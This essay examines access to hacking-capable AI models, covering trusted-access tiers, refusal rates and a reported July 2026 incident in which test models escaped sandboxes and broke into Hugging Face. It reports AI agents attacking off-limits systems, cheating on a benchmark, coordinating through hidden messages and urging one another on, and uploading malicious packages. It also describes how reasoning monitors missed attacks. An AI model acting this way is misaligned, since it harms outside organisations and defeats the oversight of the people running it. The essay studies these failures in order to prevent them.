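Anthropic's case depends on timing. By Epoch AI's central estimate, other models would reach Mythos Preview's April level about seven months later, in early November, if ordinary progress continued. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have such models within six to 12 months. Attackers who then used a similar model could not find the flaws that defenders had already fixed, at least on machines whose owners had installed the patches.

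A small group of members can also protect many people outside it. When Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a flaw, a hospital that isn't part of Glasswing gets the patch in its next update. Each new member adds employees who could misuse the model and accounts that criminals could steal. It therefore made sense to start with organisations whose code runs almost everywhere.

The argument is much weaker for software that few others use. A company that writes appointment software for 200 clinics would affect far fewer than 100 million people, and no member of Glasswing is likely to scan its code. If criminals get a cyber-capable model, that company will have had no head start in defending against it. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing, it accepted that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

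Foreign defenders had a similar complaint at first, because every launch partner was American and defenders abroad often depend on local software. The June expansion partly addressed this. But members abroad also depend on the US government for access, and ten days after the expansion it cut off foreign access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations would be protected first, and it was not a neutral party. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Anthropic can reply that nobody else could have chosen quickly in April, and that almost anyone would have included the companies it picked. That is a good defence of how the first 50 were chosen, but a weaker argument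 for letting Anthropic keep choosing. At launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over such work. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from organisations it turned down.

Because repairs were slow, companies that can fix their own code had a better claim to early access to Mythos Preview than people who scan open-source projects. Giving it to more of these companies would have led to more repairs, while more scanning would mostly have added to the open-source maintainers' backlog of bugs.

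In August Anthropic found a partial way to serve that group. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, such as to write an exploit. The developer of the clinics' software could use this without joining Glasswing if it paid for a business plan. A list of flaws could still help an attacker who passed off somebody else's code as his own. Since October, Glasswing's members have been part of a wider system of access tiers for security professionals.

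### The same class of model for the public

On 9 June, two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Fable 5 cost less than half the price Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview.

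Fable 5 has classifiers, separate filters that look for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 is less capable at hacking. It succeeded in 16.6% of runs on a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that they were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests (Knowledge Hub Media's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

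A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. It had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, so that they would stop attackers without getting in defenders' way. The release is easier to reconcile with that statement because Anthropic largely gave up on precision in Fable 5, which blocks dual-use security work no matter who requests it.

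The filters made the release safer as long as they held, but a reported weakness in them contributed to the June export order. They also blocked so much that the public release did little for the defenders Glasswing had left out. A penetration tester at a small firm could use Fable 5 to write her report, but if she asked for an exploit to prove that a flaw in a client's system was real, the older model answered instead.

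## Identity-checked access to cyber models

OpenAI and Anthropic relax their models' safeguards for security professionals who can show who they are and what work they do. OpenAI began this kind of scheme, called trusted access, in February 2026, and Anthropic opened three tiers of access in October. The checks keep out many strangers and make users easier to hold to account. They are much weaker evidence that a user has permission to attack a particular server, and they don't stop an AI agent from going beyond its instructions.

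### Why OpenAI started checking identities

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to explain the scheme. Either an engineer or a thief might send it, so OpenAI looks at who is asking. The company also expected other developers, including those of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to have them first.

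At launch, individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer blocks, and a few organisations could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for its models, aimed at teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

By April OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The first organisations to join included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

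### Filters, refusals and cyber-permissive models

Filters outside the model can block a request, and the model itself may refuse one that gets through. Basic trusted access loosens the filters but does not change the model. A "cyber-permissive" model has had extra training so that it refuses less.

OpenAI's first such model was GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It accepts more security requests than GPT-5.4 and can analyse software without the source code, using only the compiled program that customers usually receive. Analysts need this ability to study malware, which criminals distribute without source code.

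OpenAI described the May preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much better at hacking. The full version, released in June, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, the benchmark of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026)). Vetted users therefore get a stronger tool as well as fewer refusals, so admitting the wrong person does more harm.

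OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95.0% of a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals had frustrated researchers, answered 57.3%. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% with them off, so almost all of its refusals came from its training.

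OpenAI chose requests more aggressive than most defenders need, so basic trusted access may still be useful despite the 2.0% figure. A model that answers more requests is also not always the better tool. On ExploitBench, the harder test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard step limit. The cyber model also scored lower on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

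OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's engine that an attacker could combine. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. These could give users privileges they should not have.

### One flaw at three levels of access

In December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw that let attackers run commands on a web server. A retailer that has installed the patch might want to check that its own server is safe. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how its models responded to requests about this flaw at three levels of access.

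OpenAI first asked for a working exploit. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or a filter stopped the conversation. When the model did reply, it offered safer help, such as a program that checks which software version a server runs and rules for spotting attacks in its logs. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. At this level of access, the retailer could see how the attack works but not whether it works on its own site.

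OpenAI then asked the models to test the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command that reports the machine's operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and suggested checking software versions instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program that looks for likely targets at the given address, tries the exploit and records the result. It tested the program by breaking into a local practice server.

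The prompt gave a web address but no evidence that the user owned it. A criminal with an approved account could have typed the same words about a competitor's site. At this level, the model relies on what the user promised when applying.

The division of work between the August models is much the same. Even without filters, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses to run penetration tests on live business systems, and OpenAI directs people who need such tests to the cyber model. In another published example, OpenAI asked for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. Such a program could help a tester show what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop, but it could also help a thief take over the employee's accounts.

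In May, OpenAI said that basic trusted access would still block credential theft, techniques for hiding in a network, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. At the most permissive tier, whether the model helps depends less on the technique than on whether the user is authorised to attack the system. Some safeguards remain even at that tier, and OpenAI's policy forbids unauthorised attacks at every tier. But the model usually has to rely on the user's claim to be authorised.

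### How the tiers changed

In August OpenAI moved trusted access into Daybreak, its range of security products, and named the tiers Blue and Red. Both the models and the rules for using them have changed several times since February:

| 2026 | Basic trusted access | Most permissive access |
|---|---|---|
| February | Fewer blocks on existing models | By invitation |
| April | Fewer blocks on existing models | GPT-5.4-Cyber |
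| May | GPT-5.5 with looser filters | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| August | Daybreak Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters | Daybreak Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| End of November | Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older models | Red: fewer refusals on the newest models too; GPT-6 Cyber by separate approval |

In August, the basic tier, Blue, covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest general model on the market. By the end of November, OpenAI was applying its standard safeguards to Blue users of its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Defenders who wanted fewer refusals from that model needed Red, which is closed to new individual applicants.

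### From application to removal

If the retailer wants Daybreak, an administrator applies for the whole company and describes its security team, the work it plans and the account it will use. OpenAI may ask for further proof of identity. It weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

Approval takes effect only when the administrator turns on access for particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an employee must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. This precaution is sensible because someone who needs help with a spreadsheet should not use a model with relaxed safeguards.

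Since 1 September, individual users have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that a fake login page cannot copy. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, it let organisations instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing. GPT-6 Cyber has stricter requirements, including that organisations connect only from approved network addresses.

The retailer may test systems it owns or has explicit permission to test. It may not resell access or build Daybreak into a product for customers. OpenAI monitors use and strongly encourages Codex users to turn on "auto-review", which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen and can block them.

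In August OpenAI said that applicants who failed the identity check could not retry or appeal, and that its support staff could not explain or overrule individual results. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Blue after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. The fault suggests that some people had got in without passing the intended check, and it led to others losing access though they had done nothing wrong.

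### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's public models block most cyber work. Approved users get fewer blocks, including on the Mythos models that Anthropic had kept for members of Project Glasswing. The details are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
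| Main uses | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Attack tests of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

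Under these rules, Defense Access would be enough for the retailer to check the React flaw on its own server, but a full penetration test of its website would need Red Team Access. A power company would usually need only Defense Access, unless its own team runs penetration tests on the systems that control the grid.

Anthropic bans some acts in every tier, including mass destruction of data, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also refuses any request that states a malicious purpose, though a careful criminal will not state one. The bans on specific acts are easier to enforce than a ban on unauthorised testing, because a request to wipe a thousand machines looks dangerous even if the user owns them.

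Anthropic asks for evidence beyond a passport. An in-house red team must show that its company has a security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The team must also provide professional certificates, public research or a redacted report of past work. An established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as CREST accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability.

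A firm that tests clients' systems needs separate approval for that service. Its staff must operate the model, and clients may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for approved partners. These rules prevent clients from using the model without being checked themselves, but they also give testers more paperwork to complete before a job.

Anthropic's scheme is more generous to individual researchers than OpenAI's. Anthropic's Defense Access includes the Mythos models, whereas OpenAI's Daybreak Blue keeps the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for penetration testing.

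### When a verified user attacks

Identity checks work best against people who need to stay anonymous. A banned criminal can open another ordinary account within minutes, but needs another convincing identity to get back into a trusted tier. A tester whose real name and employer are on file also risks their career by misusing the model. And because the model stays on the developer's computers, a dishonest customer cannot pass around copies of it as criminals did with Cobalt Strike.

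These deterrents depend on the public model's safeguards. An attacker who can jailbreak the public model has no reason to apply for access to the permissive one, and UK AISI's experts have often broken OpenAI's cyber safeguards within hours. The identity check still has some value, because the permissive models can be more capable and a jailbreak may stop working after an update.

An employee of an approved firm may have a clean record and later attack a former employer. The developers therefore combine identity checks with legal promises, monitoring and the power to withdraw access. This is reasonable, but a developer cannot tell from monitoring whether a test is authorised unless it knows which systems belong to the customer or its clients.

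A better check would connect the account to its targets. Website owners can already prove they control a site by placing a code on its server, and a developer could require the same proof before an agent attacks the site. For a client's network, the client could confirm the scope and dates. This would not suit every job, since a researcher examining downloaded software has no live target to register. But it would fix the weakness in OpenAI's example, where an address alone was enough. In June OpenAI said it would work with businesses to add details of the systems they operate to its safeguards, which could be a step towards such a check.

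### Stolen accounts and straying agents

The evidence of misuse is clearest for stolen accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports attempts at fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks over the preceding months, some using business customers' stolen credentials. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring how customers use the model. These cases show that attackers want reputable companies' accounts, but not how often criminals take over trusted accounts, because business customers are a much wider group than vetted security teams.

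Even a small risk per account adds up as a scheme grows. If each account has a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is:

- 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9% for 50 accounts;
- 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3% for 5,000 accounts.

The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, but a company that admits thousands of defenders should expect some accounts to be stolen and plan to limit the damage. Hardware keys help because a thief needs more than a password. Anthropic also restricts API keys, the codes that let a program use an account without anyone logging in. In Defense Access, API keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic will not allow them there. It also limits the number of users in the higher tiers, which further reduces the risk.

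The records kept for monitoring could also show a thief flaws that clients have not yet fixed. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data unless they already have an exemption. It is developing a system that would store the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and still check them for misuse. That would make Anthropic's computers a less valuable target, but the customer's cloud account would still need protection.

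An agent can also attack the wrong system while an honest person is using it, which an identity check would not prevent. In OpenAI's hacking exercise with off-limits systems nearby, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems more than half the time. OpenAI's agents have also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an incident that did not involve GPT-5.6-Cyber.

To reduce this danger, OpenAI trained the model introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it launched on 5 November, to stay within the limits researchers set. OpenAI also advises users of its cyber models to work in isolated environments and specify which systems an agent may touch. Those limits are more dependable if the surrounding software enforces them, because the agent then cannot reach a forbidden system even if it misreads its instructions. OpenAI should require this for the most permissive models instead of only advising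 it.

The number of approved accounts suspended for misuse, with the reasons, would be better evidence of how well trusted access works than the number of defenders admitted. The count should separate dishonest users, stolen accounts and agents that exceeded their instructions, because each problem needs a different fix.

### Defenders who do not qualify

The checks are easiest for organisations that already have security departments. A small testing firm without a recognised credential can join Anthropic's Red Team tier only if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work. A tester starting a business alone would fail the second condition. She could instead qualify by getting her firm credited for a published vulnerability, though access to the model might have helped her find one sooner.

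Location can also count against an applicant. In its October description of the criteria for its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the organisation's access or force it to hand that access over. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, because a government that can compel a local company to cooperate could get access through that company without applying itself. But an honest hospital in such a country cannot change the country's laws, and Anthropic does not say which countries concern it.

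Anthropic reviews every organisation for Specialized Access with the US government. American officials may therefore help decide whether a foreign power company can use the model to test its own grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations in the United States and abroad. By June, OpenAI had arranged trusted access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions, which will help defenders there more than those elsewhere.

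The companies reply that defenders can benefit from the models without direct access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes approved partners, including Accenture, IBM and the testing firm NCC Group, that use the restricted models on behalf of customers. A hospital with no security researchers may gain more from such a partner than from a model it does not know how to use. This answer is much weaker for an independent tester, who would have to send her clients to a larger competitor.

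Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. In April, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted clear, objective criteria with more automation. It now judges applicants on whether they can strengthen the wider security community, a much more subjective test that favours companies with many customers.

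Many defenders still faced frequent refusals in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some restrictions on the strongest tools are worth keeping despite these refusals, but a refusal without an explanation or appeal is hard to justify. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. OpenAI could at least tell applicants whether the problem was an unreadable document, a missing qualification or a judgement about risk, so that an honest researcher with a bad passport scan could replace it.

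## The Hugging Face breach and the argument for unrestricted access

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the safeguards on those models blocked the work, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The breach showed that a capability test can do damage. It is also the best-known example of safeguards hindering defenders, some of whom now argue that they need models whose limits they control.

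### What ExploitGym measures

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that university researchers designed with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers built it from 898 flaws in real software, with 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026).

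For each flaw, the model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To prove its exploit works, the model must submit a "flag", a secret string it can read only by running unauthorized commands. A second AI then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

The researchers gave each model two hours per flaw, with its safeguards off and the software's standard defences disabled. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). The next best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded on 54. Turning the standard defences back on cut the success rates substantially, but some exploits still worked.

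ExploitGym starts from known flaws, so it covers only part of an attack. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also found unknown flaws, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine.

### How the models reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI system that took many thousands of actions over a weekend and got into some internal datasets. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack while running with reduced safeguards, as is usual in capability tests. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that did most of the damage and that OpenAI never meant to release.

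OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. But the models could download software packages from an internal server that was online. The models found previously unknown flaws in that server and used them to escape the sandboxes. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to ExploitGym, and broke in using other unknown flaws, as well as passwords and keys that people had accidentally published.

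OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from having access to one machine to having administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Copies of the model that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving each other messages on the package server, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. The share would have been 22% if they had discussed all tasks equally.

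The intrusion did not improve the copies' scores. Most copies had already worked out the flag by cheating, but they had read online that a judge would also check their method. They kept attacking Hugging Face to find a proper solution, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

Some copies refused to take part. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, until a fellow copy messaged it to "GO". It treated the message as authorisation and continued, though a human penetration tester could not treat a colleague's encouragement as permission.

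### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the test. In late May, one of its teams saw the models exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package server, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A week later, the models' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The models reached the internet again on 8 July.

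The break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's next alert came only on 19 July and concerned an attack on OpenAI's own network. In between, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. The two companies realised on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident, after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its models' files.

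OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. This claim is probably right, though it is easier to catch an attack after studying it. The June alert shows that monitoring helps only if whoever receives the warning has clear instructions to stop the test.

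Outsiders from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, have checked part of OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days for the investigation, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### Other tests that hit real targets

The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during six of those runs. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape from it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

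In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Opus 4.7 attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then stole and used that company's credentials. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

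In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it later changed its mind. It replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed.

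On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar case in which its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test. According to The News, Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had reported. In a letter to Meta two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company had adequate rules for deciding when to reduce a model's safeguards during tests.

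In tests at Irregular, an OpenAI model also broke into a real website, and Google's Gemini broke into three companies. Google learned of the Gemini cases in July but did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, according to a running list of such accidents by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised that a company was real.

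One supplier's faulty test environment led to break-ins by models from four leading developers. Any law that requires capability tests carries this risk, because qualified testers are scarce and many developers would use the same few. More tests would also mean more chances for an accident. The law should therefore set rules for containing models as well as testing them, and require testers to report any break-in promptly to the victim and the regulator.

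### Whether tests should have internet access

UK AISI connected one of its tests to the internet on purpose. Real attackers can go online to download tools, so a model tested offline may look less dangerous than it is. The developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of hacking exercises that the institute carried out with seven models in late July. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the models had come close to succeeding.

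The instructions were partly to blame. OpenAI (2026) notes that they named the networks the models could attack but did not explain how the models could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules.

Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against the risk of accidents. Most tests should probably stay offline, since testers can copy the tools they need into the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI's package server was meant to provide something like this, but it had its own route to the internet. The few tests that need a live connection could have a supervisor who watches throughout and can stop the test. European banks already have someone in that role when testers attack their live systems.

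A simulated internet would be safer, but it might make a model's mistakes harder to prevent. Anthropic's research model checked whether its connection was real and wrongly concluded that it had a replica of the entire internet. That conclusion will become more plausible as replicas improve.

### What the testers changed

UK AISI now requires a reason each time a test gets internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

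Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and wrote rules for resuming them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks testers to:

- keep the sandbox offline by default, and check this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision;
- confirm that the exercise has a solution;
- state which systems and actions are allowed;
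- monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Testers should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, the model has a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

Monitoring needs to cover more than the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 run, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Network traffic records would be a useful further check because they show where a connection went, regardless of what the model wrote.

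These rules should also apply to training. OpenAI's models first tried to break into the package server in May, during a training task about a spreadsheet whose linked files they could not open. A law that covered only hacking tests would not have applied to those first attempts.

### Why Hugging Face switched models

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. It wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant giving the agents real attack commands and exploit code. The staff first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests.

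They then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. With its help they finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The disclosure does not say how long the refusals delayed them, or that the refusals let the attacker do more damage. The refusals could have done much more harm to a company that lacked the hardware or the staff to run its own model.

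The programmer who keeps the list of accidents called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The argument for unrestricted access runs roughly as follows:

1. AI lets attackers work faster than people can follow, so defenders need capable AI too.
2. Defensive work often involves the same material as an attack, and safeguards cannot reliably tell the two apart.
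3. Attackers can avoid safeguards by jailbreaking a commercial model or running an open-weight one.
4. Safeguards therefore hold back defenders more than attackers.
5. Defenders should have capable models that no outside company can stop them from using.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model that they can run themselves, and to check it, before they need it. It also says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in a comment that OpenAI published, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

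The security researchers at Cisco Talos are more concerned with who controls the safeguards than with removing them altogether. *The safety penalty* argues that commercial models become more restrictive as they get better at hacking, and that security teams need models that won't refuse during an attack. According to a summary by CyberExperts, Talos wants teams to be able to adapt safeguards to their needs and temporarily relax some of them under authorised conditions.

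### Whether the attacker had better access

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it supposed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attacker was in fact a developer's own research model, which no criminal could have rented or downloaded. The breach therefore shows that safeguards can block a defender, but not that criminals had an equally good model.

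ExploitGym gives some idea of the difference at the time. GLM-5.1, the version before the one Hugging Face used, solved four of the 898 tasks, while Mythos Preview solved 157. An attacker limited to that open-weight model was much worse off than one with unrestricted access to the best commercial model would have been. OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of its research model soon, so restrictions on commercial models may only buy time. (Attacks in the autumn gave more evidence of what criminals can do with open-weight models.)

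The same comparison suggests that defenders do not always need the strongest hacking model. Reading a log is easier than carrying out the attack, so GLM 5.2 could analyse the log of an attack by a model that was probably much better at hacking. A tester who has to prove that a new flaw is exploitable has a better case for access to the strongest model.

### Whether trusted access would have been enough

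OpenAI responded by bringing Hugging Face into its trusted access programme and urging other defenders to apply. If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, OpenAI's models would probably have refused fewer of its requests, though the basic tier might still have blocked some.

Joining a trusted access program during an attack is much less useful than joining beforehand. Anthropic aims to decide on basic applications within two days, but even that would be too slow, since OpenAI's models spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. Trusted access therefore works well for companies that plan ahead, but poorly for a hospital that discovers on a Saturday that it needs help.

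Developers could do more for that hospital without opening their models to everyone. They could approve national response teams and established forensic firms in advance, and let them vouch for a victim within an hour. They could also offer a service that reads attack logs and returns only a timeline, a list of stolen credentials and advice on containment. An attacker who misused it would learn something about detection but would not get a new exploit. Anthropic already places similar limits on what users can do with Mythos 5 when it scans business customers' code.

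The filters also need to improve for everyone else. Explaining a malicious command in a server log is less dangerous than writing one, and a filter that assessed the likely answer as well as the submitted text could treat the two requests differently. It would still make mistakes, because a detailed explanation can teach someone how to carry out an attack, but it should block fewer people who are clearly responding to one.

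### What else self-hosting offered

Trusted access would not have given Hugging Face the other advantage of GLM 5.2, which kept the attack data and the credentials in it on the company's own systems. During an investigation, a victim may not know who the attacker is or which outside companies are safe. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI, they would have gone to the company whose models had attacked it. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, but nobody at Hugging Face could have known that at the time.

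A model on the defender's own machines also cannot become unavailable because a developer changes its filters or a government orders it offline, as happened to two Anthropic models in June. Defenders therefore have a good reason to keep an open-weight model ready even if trusted access works perfectly.

But self-hosting will not help everyone. Cisco Talos itself says that most security teams cannot realistically build and run a leading model in-house because it takes too much computing power and expertise. For a small company, the practical way to follow Hugging Face's advice may be to hire a response firm that already runs such a model, though the company would then have to trust that firm with its data.

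### Whether attackers would gain too

If developers removed safeguards for anyone who claimed to be a defender, attackers would make the same claim, as they already do. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* reports that Talos studied real prompts from attackers and found that simply saying the user had permission was usually enough to get the model to comply. Safeguards that block a real victim and accept an attacker's word are badly designed. But that is a reason to check users properly rather than remove the safeguards, which would help attackers as well as defenders.

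The accidents during testing are another reason for caution. In each case, developers or testers had reduced the safeguards, and the models attacked outsiders when nobody wanted them to. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A hospital with an unrestricted agent could cause the same kind of accident and would have far less experience than OpenAI in containing it.

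This danger depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only reads logs does not need internet access or working passwords, so a defender can keep it in a sealed environment and safely remove most of its filters. An agent that tests live systems needs a connection, so its mistakes can affect other people's networks. The case for unrestricted access is therefore strongest for analysis after an attack, which is what Hugging Face was doing, and weakest for autonomous attacks on live networks.

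It is still unclear how often safeguards block legitimate defenders, because only one case is well documented. Talos recommends that security teams record their models' refusals. Developers could also publish refusal rates for approved users, with separate figures for log analysis, malware study and exploit writing. Defenders would then find out before an attack if a new model refused twice as much log analysis as the last one.

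## Open-weight models and the attacks of autumn 2026

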